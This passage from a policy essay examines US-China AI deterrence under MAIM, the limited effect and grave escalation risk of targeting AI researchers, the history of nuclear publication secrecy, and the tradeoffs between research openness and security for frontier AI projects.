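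Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, and then to wider hostilities. States on this ladder target people mainly to reach machines or secrets. They might extort an insider, spy on scientists or press a traveller for information. None of the rungs involves harming researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to attract more researchers through easier immigration, and they oppose removing Chinese staff from American laboratories.

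The logic of MAIM doesn't clearly rule out attacks on people, though. Like all securitization, it rests on the premise that national survival is at stake. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to America's preemptive effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They wrote three months after the war of June 2025, but they don't discuss whether the killing of Iranian scientists belongs in the comparison. It would be better if they ruled out such killings.

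Critics doubt that MAIM would work even against machines. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves gradually, so it offers no moment to respond as obvious as a nuclear launch. Sabotage might also provoke a military response, or fail because a company can rebuild a data center or train its model elsewhere. Rehman and two RAND colleagues add that a state that abandons its project under threat loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily to defend its project.

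That reply creates another problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Much of what a state sees comes from people who travel, publish and change jobs. A government that confines its researchers therefore makes deterrence less stable, even if it doesn't accept the theory.

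### Would attacks on researchers stop a project?

Measures against researchers would probably do less damage than attacks on machines. With an exponent of 0.3 on researchers, losing half its computing power would slow a project by 38%, while losing half its researchers would slow it by 19%. No state could plausibly remove half of a rival's researchers without starting a war. The remaining researchers would still have the model weights, the code and the records of earlier experiments.

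Attacks on researchers would also be badly timed. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human help. A rival would be most alarmed at that point, when human researchers would matter least. Attacks on them would do the project more harm years earlier, when it had crossed no agreed line and the attacker would have the weakest excuse.

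The risk of escalation is much greater than in the earlier cases because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which Egypt, Iraq and Iran did not. A government can keep quiet about a cyberattack while it decides what to do, but that would be very hard if its citizens had been killed at home. Each side can also easily reach the other's researchers, so neither could expect to be the only one attacking them.

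The opposing argument is that fear could slow progress even if nobody were hurt. If threats led 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers to resign, progress would slow by about 6% with an exponent of 0.3, or 14% with an exponent of 0.7. It would slow more if the people with the best alternatives left first, since they are often the strongest researchers. Recruits might also stay away, as they may have done in Iran. Paying for guards would not solve this, because engineers with young children may not want a job that requires a guard.

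Fear could slow a private company for a while, but it is much less likely to slow a country. Many of the 200 would join other companies in the same country, and the government might move the rest to a guarded site where its rival could see even less. A temporary delay of 6% is about three weeks a year, which is very little to gain from threatening the citizens of a nuclear power.

### What Flyorov noticed in the journals

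In February 1939, weeks after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. By the end of the year physicists had written about a hundred papers on fission. Physicists in the United States began to withhold their papers in 1940, but two years later the absence of those papers revealed the work they were trying to hide.

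The agreement came only after *Physical Review*, an American journal, published a paper in June 1940 by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium. The results pointed to the existence of plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organized a committee to review sensitive papers for American journals. The system was voluntary. A paper that the committee held back kept its original submission date, so the author still got credit for the discovery when it was published, often in 1946.

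In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor, but the result was withheld from publication. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, probably because of impurities, and the German program relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing the American figure might have exposed the error. Historians disagree about how much difference that would have made, since another German physicist had suspected the impurities and officials thought purer graphite would cost too much.

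The same silence alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause, and had reported it in *Physical Review* in 1940. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no responses, and saw that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to restart Soviet work.

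Flyorov's letter was probably not decisive. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb in 1941, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Still, Flyorov's inference was correct, and he needed no secret information to make it.

A halt in publication would be harder to interpret in AI than it was in nuclear fission, where papers stopped suddenly after everyone had been publishing. American AI companies have kept their best methods to themselves for years, mainly because of competitors, so a foreign government would learn almost nothing from one more unpublished method. Chinese companies publish much more. If several of them stopped within a few months, American analysts would notice and might well assume the most threatening explanation.

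### The rule that fundamental research stays open

After the Second World War the United States classified most nuclear weapons work but left the rest of science largely open. Officials reconsidered this around 1980, when they feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research. In 1982 the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded the same year that very little of what the Soviet Union gained came from universities. It recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning the country should rely on staying ahead.

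President Reagan adopted much of this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controlling federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. This test is meant to be clear, so that a professor knows before she starts whether her project is secret, instead of learning halfway through that an official considers it sensitive.

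NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The directive therefore protects a university group that studies how neural networks learn, but it does not require an AI company to publish how it trained its latest model.

The government also cannot simply classify what that company knows. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can cover it wherever it originates. To close off frontier AI research, the government would need contracts with the companies, broader export controls or a new law.

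NSDD-189 is also weaker than it looks. It is a presidential directive, so a later president can revoke it, and it allows restrictions that other laws impose. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that it still applied. But agencies have continued to use contracts to limit publication of some unclassified research, and the China Initiative scared many scientists away from collaborations that the directive does not restrict.

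### How open AI research is in 2026

The leading American companies now publish long reports on the safety tests of each new model but very little about how they made it. As recently as 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in full. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. The average transparency score that a Stanford-led group gives AI companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the group had also changed some of the questions.

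Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the opposite effect. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release strong ones and often explain their methods. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek's R1 after peer reviewers had asked for more detail on its training and safety. The Trump administration also supports open models, largely because it wants other countries to adopt American AI before Chinese AI, as the Modern War Institute essay explains.

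China's position looks contradictory because DeepSeek's researchers can publish a method worldwide but may need permission to go abroad and discuss it. Tacit knowledge is a partial explanation. A researcher answering questions may reveal more than the company chose to put in the paper, including what failed.

Researchers still meet, but with more difficulty. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some people could not get American visas. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced a main conference in Sydney from 6 December, with satellite events in Atlanta and Paris. More sites help students who cannot get a visa for one of the countries, but they also divide people who would once have met in one place. They do not remove the need for some Chinese researchers to get permission to leave China.

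Sanctions have also affected who can review and submit papers. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced limits on submissions from institutions under American sanctions and narrowed them after Chinese scientific organizations protested. Both episodes suggest that organizers who fear breaking a rule can exclude more people than it requires.

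Researchers in the United States and China, the two countries that produce most AI research, still write papers together, but these are a small share of the total. *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors from institutions in both countries among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, or about 3%. The share was much the same in 2024, so these figures don't show a collapse in cooperation. The science agreement that the two governments renewed in December 2024 covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies.

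Official contact on AI safety increased in 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May to hold new talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that later that month they announced a regular dialogue, to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

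An incident channel could interrupt the spiral if each side used it to explain measures that look threatening. The channel was not ready for this use in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. Experts must be able to travel to these meetings, so exit controls and visa refusals could stop them even if both governments wanted them to continue.

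### A Los Alamos for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Some versions of the idea would move leading researchers to a guarded site, as the Army did at Los Alamos.

The main attraction is protection from theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) uses RAND's five levels of security for AI models. The highest is meant to defend against the most capable cyber-espionage organizations, which may have more than 1,000 staff. It would require sealed buildings, computers with no outside connection, checks on every component and constant monitoring of staff. Even then, once customers were using a model, a rival could learn something from it by training another model on its answers. Staff could also leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did when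 they passed information to the Soviet Union from the original Los Alamos, despite its fences and censors.

The largest loss would be of researchers. An American security clearance can take months or years, and many Chinese-born researchers might never get one. Others would refuse to live in isolation. The policy analyst Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if the government ordered top engineers to rural North Dakota, they would go to a start-up instead. Physicists who wanted to work on fission in 1943 had few alternatives, and the United States was at war.

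A rough calculation shows when the exchange might be worthwhile. Suppose a closed project loses 300 of its 1,000 researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, it would move about 10% more slowly and lose about five weeks of progress a year. If 100 of the 300 joined an equally large rival, the rival would gain another week and a half. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, the project would have to cut the chance of theft in a given year by about 26 percentage points to make up for the lost researchers. With a three-month lead, it would have to cut it by about 52 points. The required reduction is probably larger, because a rival would not learn how to build the next model from a stolen one.

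Secrecy can also let mistakes go unnoticed. The Army had not told workers at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant about the dangers of enriched uranium, and they stored it in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit from Los Alamos, and Richard Feynman went to explain the physics to the plant's engineers. Inside Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists discuss each other's work at a regular colloquium, although General Groves preferred to keep groups apart. A closed AI project could hold similar discussions, but it could not easily replace the thousands of outsiders who test a public model and report what they find.

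Outside scrutiny matters more if the model might be dangerous. Officials whose careers depended on the project would control the evidence about the model's safety, and researchers with doubts might break the law by sharing them. Congress could help by giving independent experts clearances and access to the models. But a few dozen cleared experts would find fewer faults than an open research community, and the project would have a say in who got a clearance.

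*Superintelligence Strategy* raises a different objection, that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and respond accordingly. A guarded town full of the country's best AI researchers would be visible by satellite, and China could infer the project's existence from it, as Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from the journals.

Isolating fewer researchers is easier to justify. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most staff don't need direct access to a frontier model's weights, and that the strictest rules only need to cover the small groups who do. If a company isolated 100 of its 1,000 researchers and 30 of them left, it would lose about three days of progress a year instead of five weeks. The weights would be nearly as safe as if all 1,000 were isolated in the desert, but the training methods would not, because the other 900 would still know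 them and could take a job anywhere.
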